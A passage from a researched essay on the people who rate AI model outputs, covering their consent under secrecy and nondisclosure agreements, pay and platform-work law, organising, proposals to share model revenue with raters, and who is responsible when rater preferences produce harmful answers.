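McKee used a language model to read papers from two large AI conferences and pick out those that collected new data from people. Of these, 17.5% reported informed consent. The figure was 43.8% at NeurIPS in 2021 and 2022, but 2.6% at AAAI from 2021 to 2023. NeurIPS introduced a checklist in 2021 that asks authors about research with people, which may explain part of the difference.

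Both counts measure what researchers wrote, and some may have obtained consent without mentioning it. If Kaushik and colleagues are right about labelling work, many of the 703 papers also had no human subjects and needed no review. The counts cover published papers, so we can learn little from them about the raters companies hire to train commercial models. The counts are better evidence that researchers didn't routinely report consent than that they broke the rules.

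### What companies tell workers

Outlier's *Community Guidelines* (2023) state the general purpose of workers' tasks, which is to speed up the development of AI by "creating high-quality training data." They also forbid workers to disclose who the customers are, share project information with other workers, or discuss projects outside approved channels.

Workers' accounts are consistent with those rules. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* draws on interviews with more than 50 people who worked for Outlier and its competitors, nearly all of whom helped train language models. Outlier gave its clients and projects code names such as Cabbage Patch and Jellyfish Rubrics, and most workers didn't know who they were working for. One said the company strictly forbade them even to discuss their suspicions. Workers also had to sign non-disclosure agreements.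 A rater in this position can consent to the task, but she doesn't know who is training the model or for what purpose, which are basic facts about the role.

Direct evidence about contracts is rarer, and the best of it concerns content moderators rather than raters. For *Auditing African Content Moderators' Working Conditions* (2026), Tighanimine, Pidoux and colleagues helped five workers in Kenya and Nigeria request their personal data from their employers under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). The regulation covered these workers because their employers, Teleperformance and Sama, had offices in Europe or moved personal data into or out of it. Through requests made between November 2024 and March 2025, four of the five obtained a contract or appointment letter, and the two who had worked for Sama also obtained their non-disclosure agreements. Their employers had never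 given them these documents.

The contracts contained very little about the work. Teleperformance hired one worker as a "customer service representative" and told another that the job would only involve translation, but both ended up moderating content. One of the two Sama workers received a job description that never used the words "content moderation" or mentioned traumatic material. These workers did not have enough information to consent even to the task.

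The non-disclosure agreements covered information about employees as well as business secrets, and they lasted five years after the job ended. Sama could seek a court order against a worker who broke them. Tighanimine and colleagues argue that the agreements prevented workers from discussing their hours and tasks, which they would need to do to unionize. Five workers are too few to show what is typical, and the moderators among the paper's co-authors have campaigned against these conditions, but the wording comes from the companies' own documents.

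Someone can also receive honest information and still do work she never agreed to. A moderator whom Ajmani and colleagues call Fiona saw samples at her interview and heard that the job might be slightly challenging. The company then assigned her gruesome videos of the war in her home country. She also didn't realise her work was training an AI system.

In October 2026, the European privacy group noyb filed five complaints against Scale AI over its Outlier platform with regulators in France, Italy, the Netherlands and Austria. noyb's *AI training platform Outlier illegally surveils European platform workers* (2026) reports that more than 900,000 people are on the platform, and accuses the company of invasive tracking and of forcing workers to undergo biometric identity checks to earn money. According to EconoTimes' *noyb Files Five EU Privacy Complaints Over Scale AI's Outlier Platform* (2026),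 the French complaint alleges that one tracker logged cursor movements and keyboard input, and other complaints allege that Outlier did not answer workers' requests for their own data.

Scale AI called the allegations "unfounded and inaccurate" the next day. It told Reuters that it discloses its practices and requires consent to them, and that it uses its tools to prevent fraud, protect clients' confidential information and pay people accurately. The regulators have announced no findings.

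The company appeals to consent, and workers do click to agree, but the legal case for monitoring them doesn't depend on their agreement. *The people training AI say they're being surveilled* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that Outlier's August 2026 notice about screen monitoring expressly does not rely on consent under the GDPR. It relies on legitimate interests, as the privacy policy does for improving products. Contributors may refuse monitoring and stay on the platform, but they can't then do paid work on the projects that require it.

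These complaints concern information about raters, and they would be just as serious if Outlier's workers transcribed receipts. Their outcome won't settle whether anyone asked the workers about how their judgments would be used. They do show an imbalance, since the vendor can require a rater to prove her identity while refusing to tell her who the client is.

### Employees and secret clients

Employees seldom consent to each use of their work. An engineer who designs a valve, for example, has no veto over the factories that install it. This is a good argument against asking raters to approve every product built on a model. But the engineer usually knows who employs her and roughly what the company makes, so she can object or leave.

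In 2018, thousands of Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage, and Google decided not to renew its contract. The Intercept later reported that gig workers had also contributed to the project by labelling images, but they didn't know what it was for and so couldn't object to it as the employees had.

Developers have commercial reasons for not telling raters who the client is. If a competitor learned that a developer was buying thousands of comparisons about tax law, it could guess what the developer planned to release, and no company can expect hundreds of thousands of freelancers to keep a client's name secret. Raters who knew the client might also favour or sabotage it.

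These are reasons to withhold a name, and many raters could do without one. A vendor could tell them that the client is building a general-purpose chatbot and whether the client sells to armies or border agencies. Some raters will object to a particular company, so the vendor could keep a private list of clients each rater won't work for. A rater who lists one company and then stops getting tasks can guess why, but the list would still mostly keep clients' names secret.

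Commercial reasons don't justify the Sama agreements' ban on workers discussing their own hours. Outlier's ban on sharing project information with other workers is easier to defend if raters are contracted labour. It would make no sense if they are a mini-legislature, because members would have to vote on contested questions without telling one another what the questions were.

### Whether telling raters changes their answers

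Developers might also worry that raters will answer differently if they know what their answers are for, and there is some evidence that they do. In a 2024 experiment, Lauren Treiman, Chien-Ju Ho and Wouter Kool had people play a bargaining game in which rejecting an offer leaves both players with nothing. Those who knew their choices would train an AI rejected unfair offers more often, even though doing so cost them money.

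The uninformed players may not have given the better answers. Telling people about the training spoils the measurement if a developer wants to know how they behave with their own money at stake. But a developer that wants to know how people think a machine should behave has to tell them they are judging a machine. A rater might laugh at a cruel joke in private but not want a chatbot to tell it to a teenager. On the authority model, only the informed answer counts, because people can't make a decision while believing they are filling in a survey.

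When raters judge facts, knowing the purpose should affect their ratings less, since a dose of medicine is right or wrong however the rating is used. Developers can also withhold details that would bias raters, such as which model wrote which answer, without hiding the purpose. If a study requires that raters not know the purpose, researchers can explain it afterwards and let them withdraw their answers, as psychologists do after experiments involving deception, provided this happens before the answers are used for training.

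### When refusing is hard

Disclosure may not help someone who needs the money too much to refuse the work. One worker told AlgorithmWatch that the job was "just a desperate way to get some money when you're unemployed." Katie, whom Ajmani and colleagues interviewed, said that most Mechanical Turk workers skip long consent forms because reading them is unpaid. Another interviewee, an activist the paper calls Kayla, would rather look for places where people give up power because they have no choice. She repeats the slogan "consent with coercion is not consent."

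Coercion invalidates consent, but being in need is not the same as being coerced. A patient with appendicitis has no acceptable alternative to surgery, and her consent is still valid. A robber's victim also has no acceptable alternative to handing over her wallet, but the robber put her in that position by threatening something he had no right to do. The philosopher Alan Wertheimer argued, roughly, that coercion involves a threat to leave someone worse off than she is entitled to be. By that standard, offering rating work to an unemployed person isn't coercive, even if low pay elsewhere makes it hard to refuse. It would be coercive to withhold her pay for finished work until she accepts new tracking.

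European data-protection regulators hold that employees can seldom freely consent to their employers' use of their personal data, because they depend on those employers. This may be one reason Scale AI relies on legitimate interests instead of consent. The law then requires the company to weigh its interests against the workers', which probably protects them better than consent they must give to get paid.

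A rater's consent can also be valid without showing that the terms are fair or that she approves of the model. If she takes the job because her rent is due, her agreement still allows the developer to use her judgments. But the developer can't cite that agreement as evidence that people like her endorse the values it trained into the model.

A rater's agreement would mean more if she could refuse the role without losing the income. Ajmani and colleagues describe something close to this at a company that builds AI for mental health care. A clinical expert they call Falen can say that a session is too hard to work on, and the company gives her a less distressing one. The same arrangement could cover objections to a task's purpose. A rater who didn't want to help decide how a chatbot talks about abortion could check arithmetic for the same pay instead. Developers would lose little if a few raters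 made such requests. If many did, developers would have to pay more for the refused tasks, as employers already do for night shifts.

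## Whether raters are owed more than a fair wage

A rater can know what her judgments are for, freely agree to give them, and still earn too little. People who think developers owe her more may be making any of three claims. The first is that she deserves a fair wage for her time and for the risks of the job, such as reading descriptions of violence. The second is that she deserves a share of what the model earns, because her ratings helped make it valuable. The third is that the developer must provide what she needs to serve as a constituent or representative, such as time to study a question, expert briefings and childcare.

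Developers owe raters a fair wage whether or not raters are constituents, just as they owe one to their cleaners. Any share of the value that raters are owed depends on what they contributed, and people can contribute to a product without gaining a say in how it behaves. Only support for serving as constituents, such as briefings, depends on whether raters have that role, since briefing someone is pointless if she has no part in the decision.

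### What raters earn

*Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report by the Alphabet Workers Union (AWU-CWA) and the advocacy group TechEquity, draws on a survey of 160 US data workers and 15 in-depth interviews. Respondents reported a median wage of $15 an hour and a median week of 29 paid hours, which comes to $22,620 a year. A quarter relied on public assistance, and only 23% had health insurance through their employer.

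The real hourly rate is often lower. Two thirds of respondents spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, and 26% spent more than eight. Only 30% said they were paid for this time. Someone who earns $15 an hour for 29 hours and waits another eight hours without pay makes about $11.76 an hour overall.

A union helped to run the survey, and unhappy workers may have been more likely to answer it. It also covers data workers in general, including people who grade search results. OpenAI ran the more favourable survey of its own InstructGPT contractors, which may have biased the results in the opposite direction.

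Raters often work for a supplier rather than the developer. *Big Tech sets unfair terms and conditions for AI data workers globally*, by Silva for the Dutch research organisation SOMO, uses public sources to map the companies that supply data work to Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. The 2026 map has at least 30 suppliers and is probably incomplete. Amazon appears to use 18 of them, and Google and Microsoft 15 each. A single client sometimes provides almost half of a supplier's revenue, which gives that client a lot of control over prices.

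Fairwork, a research project based in Oxford and Berlin, has scored four of the 30 suppliers on how they treat workers, and all four got less than 5 out of 10. Only two guaranteed the minimum wage, none guaranteed a living wage, and one protected workers' freedom to organise. Appen, one of the suppliers on the map, told SOMO that it has since raised its rates to at least the local minimum wage. Scale AI called parts of Fairwork's evaluation too subjective and said that its safeguards keep earnings at or above the local minimum wage. Four companies are too few to describe the whole industry, but they include suppliers to some of its largest clients.

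Specialists are in a different market. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) relays a Bloomberg report that recruiters were offering civil rights attorneys up to $400 an hour, experts in condensed matter physics $170 and software engineers up to $120. Rates also vary widely between platforms. According to AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card*, which tracks job advertisements, the median rate on 4 December 2026 for legal, medical and financial work open to US residents was $300 an hour at Surge AI and $24 at Volga Partners. These are advertised rates, and a specialist who gets two hours of work a month earns little even at a high rate.

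### New rules on platform work

A fair wage should cover more than the minutes a rater spends comparing answers. A shop assistant gets paid while the shop is empty because the owner needs her there in case a customer comes in. Whether a rater should likewise be paid while she waits for tasks depends on how free she is in the meantime. The EU's Court of Justice counts stand-by time as working time when it significantly restricts what else the worker can do. A rater who has to claim tasks within seconds would have a better case for being paid to wait than one who gets an email and can start the next day.

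Protections like these usually depend on whether a worker is an employee. The European Union's Platform Work Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024), makes employee status easier to establish. If the facts show that a platform directs and controls someone's work, the law presumes that she is its employee unless the platform proves otherwise. The directive's preamble mentions crowdwork platforms, which split jobs such as tagging into small tasks for many people. Workers hired through an intermediary must get the same protection as those the platform contracts with directly.

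The detailed instructions and agreement checks that suit the extension model are also signs of direction and control. A company that defends its treatment of raters by saying they only carry out its wishes may be helping them prove that they are employees, which could make contracted labour more expensive for developers.

The directive applies only to work performed in the EU, so it could help a rater in Lisbon but not one in Nairobi who compares the same answers for the same client. Stawiska (2026), in *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery drivers*, reports that 23 of the 27 member states missed the deadline of 2 December 2026. The day before the deadline, Simet and Bacciarelli (2026), in *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*, counted eight countries, including Germany and Denmark, that had not published a draft. Until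 a country passes its own law, workers there generally can't use the directive to sue a private company.

The International Labour Organization, the United Nations agency for labour standards, adopted the *Convention concerning decent work in the platform economy* on 12 June 2026. The convention covers online work and applies to self-employed people as well as employees. Governments that ratify it must respect platform workers' right to bargain collectively. They must also make platforms explain, on request, automated decisions that seriously harm someone's access to work.

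The convention's rules on pay are weaker. Platforms must pay everyone on time and in full, but only employees are entitled to the minimum wage, and governments need only consider extending it to others. In *Making Gig Work Pay*, Subasinghe, a lawyer for a transport workers' federation, points out that the convention doesn't directly address waiting time, but argues that older ILO conventions already cover it because they define working hours as time at the employer's disposal. Governments may not accept that reading, and it would still do little for a freelancer who has no employer.

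The convention takes effect twelve months after two countries ratify it, so it can't be in force before June 2027. It will bind only countries that ratify it. Human Rights Watch's *ILO Adopts Landmark Treaty on Gig Work* (2026) gives the vote as 406 to 8, with 36 abstentions. Many of OpenAI's InstructGPT contractors came from the United States, which voted against the convention, and Bangladesh, which abstained.

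Both texts define a "platform" as a company that manages work with automated systems, so they may not cover raters at an ordinary outsourcing firm, who would have to rely on general employment law. Neither text makes rights depend on whether the work shapes anyone's values, so the raters who are covered get the same rights as couriers and taxi drivers.

### Raters who organise

In February 2025, a complaint accused GlobalLogic, a contractor whose staff rated the output of Google's AI products, of illegally silencing workers who talked about pay. In Fortune's *Alphabet AI workers illegally silenced pay complaint alleges* (2025), Ricardo Levario, who led tasks for a team of "super-raters", says GlobalLogic introduced a policy on "social spaces" after he sent round a union survey about pay and conditions. Outlook Business' *Google's AI moderators fired for demanding better pay, trying to unionise*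 reports that GlobalLogic later dismissed him, by his account for breaking that policy. Two raters have complained of unfair dismissal to the National Labor Relations Board, the US agency that enforces the right to organise.

More than 200 contractors working on Google's AI lost their jobs in 2025. According to Tom's Hardware's *Google terminates 200 AI contractors*, some heard that the project was winding down, while others attributed the layoffs to complaints about pay and conditions. Both explanations may be partly true. Gulf News' *Google mass layoff* also mentions internal documents that reportedly show GlobalLogic automating tasks its raters were doing. Google replied that GlobalLogic and its subcontractors are the employers.

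American employees have a legal right to discuss their pay, even without a union. Independent contractors don't have this protection, and they may break antitrust law if they agree among themselves on a minimum price. So the many raters who freelance through platforms are in a weaker position than Levario was.

Organising has sometimes raised pay. Silva describes US workers at Appen who trained the Google model now called Gemini. After complaints and a campaign supported by the Alphabet Workers Union, their pay rose from $10 to $14.50 an hour. A year later, in 2024, Google announced it was ending the contract, which provided about 30% of Appen's revenue. Google said it wanted to be more efficient and would move the work to new suppliers. The timing doesn't prove that Google left because of the raise, but the case shows the limits of bargaining with a supplier, since Appen couldn't make Google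 stay.

Groups that span several suppliers might do better. Kenyan workers have formed the Data Labelers Association, and an international initiative, Data Workers United, held its first meeting online in late November 2026. *Datenarbeiter:innen hinter KI vereinen ihre Kräfte* (Dachwitz, 2026) reports that more than 100 people attended. Over the next two years, the initiative plans to build a network that offers training and helps workers with labour disputes. A congress may follow in autumn 2027. The initiative has funding from a philanthropic organisation linked to eBay's founder, Pierre Omidyar, but it is not yet a union that can negotiate a contract. Many data workers can't legally talk about their jobs, which makes it hard for them to find one another.

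Raters can bargain for paid waiting time or a right to skip violent material, and an employer that recognises their union has to listen. In Germany, works council members also get paid time off for council work. Raters, as workers, are owed this kind of support for their representatives.

A union might also ask for a say over the model's answers, but it would represent only its members. If raters and a developer used pay negotiations to decide how a chatbot should discuss abortion, users could fairly object that no one had represented them.

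### A share of the value

The idea that people who supply data deserve a share of the proceeds is older than ChatGPT. The computer scientist Jaron Lanier argued in *Who Owns the Future?* (2013) that technology companies should make small payments to people whenever the companies profit from their data. In *Radical Markets* (2018), the law professor Eric Posner and the economist Glen Weyl called this approach "data as labor". They would treat data as something users produce, rather than as a natural resource that users leave lying around, which is how companies treat it now. They would also have users form unions to negotiate a price.

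Raters already get paid, so the proposal would have to give them something on top of a wage, like an author's royalties. The developer can reply that a wage is a fair exchange for giving up royalties, because raters keep their money if the model fails, while investors lose theirs. This reply is weaker if raters accepted low pay because they had little choice, but then the obvious remedy is a higher wage.

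Some legal systems let people renegotiate their pay when a work is much more successful than expected. German copyright law allows creators to claim more if their original fee proves far too small compared with the proceeds, and the cinematographer of *Das Boot* spent years in court seeking such a payment. A similar rule for raters would be reasonable, but it would not make them constituents, just as a larger fee would not have entitled the cinematographer to re-edit the film.

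Each rater's share is hard to calculate. Three raters' judgments might be worth $90 to a developer as long as at least two of them take part. The developer would then lose nothing if any one of them left, so each rater's marginal contribution is zero, and paying them by marginal contribution would give all three nothing.

The Shapley value, a method from game theory, avoids this result. Each rater gets the average value she adds when she joins, taken over every possible order in which the raters could join one at a time. Here the second to join always adds the whole $90. Each rater is second in a third of the orders, so each gets $30. Amirata Ghorbani and James Zou adapted the method to training data in 2019. An exact calculation for 5,000 raters would require training a separate model for every possible combination of them, so researchers estimate the values from a sample.

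The answer also depends on who else counts as a contributor. Suppose the ratings are worthless without the developer's computers, and then suppose they are also worthless without the people who wrote the pretraining text, treated as a single group. The $90 divides as follows:

| Who counts as a contributor | Each rater | All three raters | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raters | $30 | $90 | – |
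| Raters and developer | $15 | $45 | $45 |
| Raters, developer and authors | $9 | $27 | $63 |

The raters did the same work in every row. If a rater argues that she is owed a share because the model couldn't exist without people like her, others can make the same argument, and each successful claim makes her share smaller.

Paying raters by contribution also requires deciding what counts as value. If the developer scores a reward model by how well it predicts the answers its own staff prefer, a rater who often disagrees with the staff will make the score worse, and her Shapley value may be negative. Paying by contribution would then reward her for guessing what the staff think. That is acceptable on the extension model, where guessing is her job, but it would defeat the purpose if the developer wanted her own judgment.

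Royalties create a milder version of the same problem. A rater who gets a percentage of a chatbot's revenue has some reason to prefer answers that keep people subscribed, including flattering ones. One rater in 5,000 can hardly affect revenue, so the temptation is probably small. Still, US federal judges must withdraw from a case if they have a financial interest in one of the parties, however small. Anyone who wants raters to judge the model independently should hesitate to give them a share of its revenue.

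### A fund for raters

Suppose a developer decides anyway to share $10 million of its income with the 5,000 raters who made the 10 million comparisons in its training data. It could pay $1 for each comparison, or $2,000 to each rater.

The average payment is $2,000 either way, but raters seldom make equal numbers of comparisons. If a fifth of the raters made 80% of the comparisons, paying by the comparison would give each of those 1,000 people $8,000 and each of the other 4,000 only $500. This rewards volume, as a payment for contribution should, but it also favours people who rate quickly or have the most free time.

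The equal payment is hard to defend as a reward for contribution, because the occasional raters would get four times what their comparisons earned. It makes more sense as a payment to members of a group. Every eligible resident of Alaska gets the same yearly dividend from the state's oil fund, whether or not they have worked in the oil industry. But Alaskans qualify by living in Alaska, and the developer would need a reason to limit membership to raters. If the model's users also qualified, and there were a billion of them, each would get one cent.

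### What jurors and voters are paid

Giving raters more standing wouldn't necessarily earn them more money. Jurors and voters both have standing, and neither gets a share of the value of their decisions. US federal courts pay jurors $50 a day, whether they are surgeons or cashiers, and jurors can't earn more by convicting or finishing early. Over an eight-hour day, $50 is less than half of what the median worker in the US survey would make at $15 an hour.

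Paying someone to vote in a US federal election is a crime, whichever candidate they choose. But ancient Athens began paying citizens to attend its assembly around 400 BC, so that poorer people could afford to come, and it paid them however they voted.

Jurors differ from voters mostly in the burden they bear. Voting may take an hour, while a trial can take weeks. By the same reasoning, a developer that asks the public to vote once on a few rules for a chatbot might owe them nothing, but one that asks people to serve on a panel for a month has to make sure they can afford to serve. Wielinga and Buijsman make this kind of argument for paying people who help to govern AI.

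Raters' standing as constituents also limits how a developer may pay them. A court that gave jurors a bonus for agreeing with the judge, or a fee for each verdict, would not get verdicts worth having. Raters often work under similar terms: many earn by the task, and some lose work if they disagree with the client too often. A developer that is only buying labour can reasonably use both incentives if it is open about them, but it would have to give them up if it wanted its raters to act as a mini-legislature.

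### Equal voices at unequal rates

A developer can pay raters different rates and still count their views equally, though paying an attorney $400 an hour and another rater $15 may seem insulting. If the attorney is checking a contract, the higher rate pays for a skill the other rater lacks. Her law degree doesn't help her judge whether a joke is cruel, but the developer may still have to pay her more to get her to take part. Similarly, courts in England and Wales reimburse jurors for lost earnings up to a daily limit, so an electrician may receive more than a pensioner even though each has one vote.

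Unequal rates do more harm by changing how many judgments a developer can buy from each person. A developer with $6,000 can get 15 hours from the attorney or 400 hours from the data worker. If it spends the same amount on each and trains on every comparison, the data worker will have about 27 times as much influence on the reward model. Similarly, a developer that buys comparisons in whichever country they are cheapest will get most of them from people with the lowest wages, which neither treats raters equally nor benefits those people. It could correct this by giving each person the same total weight, however many comparisons they made.

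Silva cites a Fairwork survey which found that crowdworkers in poorer countries face substantially worse conditions than those in richer ones, even when they do the same tasks for the same client at least as well. Because $5 buys more in Nairobi than in Boston, employers could justify paying less there, but not less than a person in Nairobi needs to live on. The difference in prices also doesn't explain worse treatment.

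For a panel that decides contested questions, the developer could avoid the issue by paying everyone the rate for the most expensive country. If 500 people served for 20 days at $250 a day, their fees would total $2.5 million, a quarter of the fund in the example above. The rest could pay for translation, childcare and expert briefings.

Ordinary raters get little help of this sort. In the US survey, 87% said they were regularly given tasks without enough training, and more than half of those who worked to estimated times thought the times were often too short to do the task accurately. As workers, they can complain that the client makes it hard to do the job well, and if they were deciding on the public's behalf, the public could complain too.

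## Who answers for the values raters supply

Well-paid raters with plenty of time can still prefer a response that later hurts someone. That person will want to know who is responsible, and the developer, the supplier and the raters can each blame the others. Raters may also want the developer to explain how it used their judgments.

### A harmful answer

Suppose a developer tells raters to pick the answer that is "more helpful and less harmful" and gives no further guidance. One prompt comes from someone who has been tired for weeks and can't concentrate. Answer A attributes this to stress and recommends rest, while answer B recommends seeing a doctor. Raters prefer A by two to one. A year later, a user with the same symptoms gets an answer like A, puts off seeing a doctor, and learns too late that she had a treatable illness.

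The prompt is similar to an example in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* by Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025). They point out that accuracy, referral to experts and a calmer patient are all desirable, and that a rater's choice depends on how she ranks them. Only her choice is recorded, not the ranking or her reasons, so nobody can later tell whether the raters who chose A thought it was accurate or just kind.

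How often the model gives A also depends on the penalty weight β. With idealised training, a two-to-one preference would make the model give A twice as often as B if β is 1. If β is 0.1, it would give A 1,024 times as often, and so would almost never give the advice that one rater in three preferred.

In *Agency Laundering and Information Technologies*, Rubel, Castro and Pham use a story from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, about a ship's captain who gets drunk and wrecks her ship, to explain what responsibility requires. The captain is morally responsible if she had a duty to keep the ship safe, her drinking is a key part of the explanation for the wreck, and she had the necessary capacities and information. Being responsible means others can fairly ask her to account for her reasons.

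A rater who chose A had a duty to judge carefully, but as one of, say, 300 raters, she contributed very little to the outcome. She probably also didn't know whether people would use the model for medical advice. The supplier had a duty to find suitable raters and pass on their questions about the instructions, so it shares the blame if it rushed them or ignored their questions. The developer meets all three conditions because it wrote the instructions, set β, could have tested the model on common symptoms, and released it.

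In Hart's story, the captain's employer has to pay for the losses even though the captain was the one who drank. The law could similarly make the developer compensate the user without first settling who was at fault. She would get her money sooner, but she might still not learn why the model generated the advice to rest.

### Whether responsibility disperses

Coyne thinks the extension model tends to leave responsibility entirely with the developer. The evidence and authority models disperse it to some degree, because they give the developer grounds for not interfering with raters' judgments. The harmful answer would then divide roughly as follows:

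| Model | Raters answer for | The supplier answers for | The developer answers for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | An honest attempt to apply the instructions | Training raters as the developer asked | The answer itself |
| Evidence | Reporting honestly and admitting ignorance | The truth of what it said about raters' expertise | Deciding that the evidence was good enough |
| Authority | A reasonable decision made in good faith | Running an honest lottery, if it recruits the panel | The question, the procedure, and carrying out the decision |

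On the evidence model, the developer would say it had good reason to trust the raters. The strength of that reason depends on how many raters there were. If three equally reliable raters judged independently and split two to one, two opposing votes would cancel out, leaving one person's opinion. If 300 such raters were each right 55% of the time and split 200 to 100 for A, the odds that A was the better answer would be about 500 million to 1. Nobody should believe that figure, because raters may share a misconception about tiredness, which is why the developer should have asked doctors.

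On the authority model, the developer would say that a legitimate panel made the decision. A panel could decide how far a chatbot should go in calming anxious people, but not whether weeks of exhaustion may be a sign of illness, which is a question of fact that a vote can't settle.

Raters can take on responsibility without reducing the developer's, just as two people who rob a bank together are each fully guilty. The word "disperse" is misleading because it suggests a fixed amount of responsibility to be divided. The developer's responsibility falls only if it had good reason to rely on someone else, and it still has to answer for that reliance. Coyne adds that it may be desirable to keep responsibility with developers so that *someone* remains responsible for harm. That is a good argument for making developers answerable under every model, but a weak one for denying the public a say on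 contested questions.

In this case, the vague instructions undermine the developer's defence anyway. They lead different raters to apply different standards, which Coyne calls "fragmentation". A developer that never told raters which standard to use can't wait until someone is hurt and then pick the model that suits it best.

### Responsibility laundering

Rubel and colleagues imagine a university department whose chair wants to abolish an unpopular subfield. She has the power to do it herself but would rather avoid the anger of the people who teach it, so she hands the decision to a committee she knows agrees with her. When the teachers complain, she says the committee decided.

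The chair has laundered her agency. By the paper's definition, someone does this when she is morally responsible for something, gives another person or process a causal role in it, and presents that person or process as having a morally relevant quality, such as neutrality or reliability. This obscures how much of the outcome she caused, so she fails to account properly for what happened. Her colleagues can ask why she set up a committee, but they don't know to ask why she wanted the subfield gone.

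Coyne adapts the idea to raters and suggests the name "responsibility laundering". A developer does this when it advertises the evidence or authority model while keeping significant parts of the extension model. Suppose the developer's staff liked a soothing tone and kept only the raters who agreed with them. After the user falls ill, the developer announces that people preferred the soothing answer. The announcement is true, but it directs attention to the raters and away from the developer's own reasons for wanting a soothing chatbot.

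Rubel and colleagues use Uber as a real example. When its app predicted higher "surge" fares, it encouraged drivers to work, and the extra drivers made those fares less likely. The company's chief executive at the time said, "We are not setting the price. The market is setting the price." But Uber had designed the system that defined a surge and used it to attract drivers. A developer that attributes its model's values to "human feedback" may likewise be describing the output of a process it designed.

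Delegation isn't always laundering. In a second version of the story, the chair also expects the committee to abolish the subfield, but she appoints it because she believes in democratic governance. Rubel and colleagues think she then has to account only for forming the committee. The two versions differ mainly in her motives, which outsiders can't see. Outsiders can more easily check whether a developer published how it chose the raters, and whether it committed itself to the result before knowing what it would be.

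The court case *Loomis* suggests another safeguard. A man challenged his prison sentence because the judge had referred to a computer-generated risk score. The Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider such scores but required independent factors to support the sentence. A developer could likewise require its staff to give a reason, besides the raters' preference, for any answer that might seriously affect someone's health or freedom. Anyone who had to explain in writing why a person exhausted for weeks should simply rest might have noticed the problem.

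### The responsibility gap

A developer might reply that nobody could have predicted this particular answer. The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that learning machines can create a "responsibility gap", because nobody has enough control over the machines' actions to take responsibility for them. One of his examples is a toy that injures a child while learning its way around a new home.

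Rubel and colleagues leave open whether such gaps exist, but they point out that the manufacturer also acted when it decided to sell a mobile, unpredictable toy heavy enough to knock over a toddler, perhaps without fully testing it. If the manufacturer then appeals to a gap by blaming the opacity of machine learning, it is laundering its agency. Similarly, the developer could foresee that people would ask about tiredness, even though it couldn't foresee each sentence its model would write.

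Another kind of gap may arise if the raters never held the value that the model learned. If most of those who chose A had the kind of non-attitudes that *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* describes, and just picked the friendlier paragraph, then nobody judged that comfort matters more than a diagnosis. Only the developer is left to answer for that priority, since it chose to treat the clicks as values.

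### Many hands

Responsibility can be hard to assign in a large organisation, even without a learning machine. The political theorist Dennis Thompson (1980), in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, calls this the problem of many hands, because so many officials contribute to a decision that it is difficult to hold any of them responsible. He rejects two common solutions, blaming whoever is at the top and blaming everyone collectively. He would instead ask what each person caused and whether they acted willingly.

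In a later article, *Responsibility for Failures of Government*, Thompson (2014) argues that the problem often shrinks when we describe the failure more precisely. We may find nobody who caused the whole of an oil spill, but we can find the people who skipped a safety precaution on the well. Similarly, a model's bad medical advice has hundreds of causes, but the failure to try the instructions on medical questions before 300 people used them has far fewer. Thompson expects competent officials to anticipate common kinds of mistakes, so the person in charge of the instructions can't plead ignorance just because she didn't foresee this prompt.

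The harm can still be greater than the sum of everyone's faults. A hurried instruction and a missing test are ordinary lapses, but together they may kill someone. Thompson therefore recommends naming people in advance to monitor how the organisation works and correct its defects, so that everyone knows whom to ask if it fails again. He criticises the official commission on the September 11 attacks for deliberately avoiding individual blame and offering explanations, such as a "failure of imagination", that didn't help anyone decide whose job to change.

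A developer could name one person to approve rater instructions and another to review answers on which raters are badly split. Thompson admits the irony that his solution to the problem of many hands adds more hands. Naming people who have no power to delay a release could also make them scapegoats. Thompson wants overseers to have the independence and information their job requires. Without those, naming them would be another way to obscure who is responsible.

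### Jurors and legislators

Raters share some features with jurors. In 1670, an English jury refused to convict the Quakers William Penn and William Mead of unlawful assembly. The court fined the jurors and jailed those who wouldn't pay. One of them, Edward Bushell, challenged his imprisonment and won, which established that courts may not punish jurors for their verdict. Courts can still punish a juror who takes a bribe or looks up the defendant online. Jurors must act in good faith, but they don't have to explain their decision.

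Legislators have less protection from the public than jurors do. They usually vote under their own names, and voters who dislike the result can remove them. This is reasonable because legislators sought power, hold it for years and can set the agenda, while jurors are summoned to hear one case.

Most raters have even less control than jurors. They don't choose the prompts, can't ask for a third answer, and don't decide whether the developer trains on their choices. Holding them responsible for the finished model would be like holding jurors responsible for conditions in the prison. Thompson accepts ignorance and compulsion as excuses, and many raters can at least plead ignorance, since non-disclosure agreements and code names keep them from learning what they are helping to build.

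Raters actually have the disadvantages of both roles. The public doesn't know who they are, so they get no credit and can't defend themselves, while the client can drop them for their judgments. According to a 2015 survey cited in *CrowdWorkSheets* (Díaz, Kivlichan and colleagues, 2022), 94% of crowdworkers had had work rejected or gone unpaid for it, often because of unclear instructions. In the fatigue case, a rater who chose B might have lost money for giving the safer answer.

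We could fairly expect raters to read both answers, refuse bribes, and say when they don't understand the question. A pharmacist hired to check doses owes more, because she sold her expertise and knew someone would rely on it. A rater who deliberately trains a model to hurt people is to blame for that, however small her effect. But we need to know a rater's instructions before we accuse her. Some of Anthropic's crowdworkers in 2022 picked the more harmful response because that was their task.

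About 20 people supplied most of the comparisons in that project, so each had far more influence than a juror who decides one case. A developer therefore has good reason to check their work more often, but no more reason to punish them for their opinions.

If a developer set up a real mini-legislature, the panel would have to answer to the public in some way, but it could do so as a body, without revealing how each member voted. Citizens' assemblies already publish their recommendations and reasons. Judges are another model, but Buyl and colleagues point out that higher courts can review and correct judges' decisions as precedents slowly develop, whereas a developer can copy a rater's unexplained choice into millions of conversations at once.

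### Anonymity

Raters need some anonymity. If a stranger could look up who approved a chatbot's answers about abortion or Gaza, the raters could face harassment, and many would give the ratings that were safest for themselves. But a developer that can't connect a rating to a person can't investigate a bribe or tell a rater what it did with her work.

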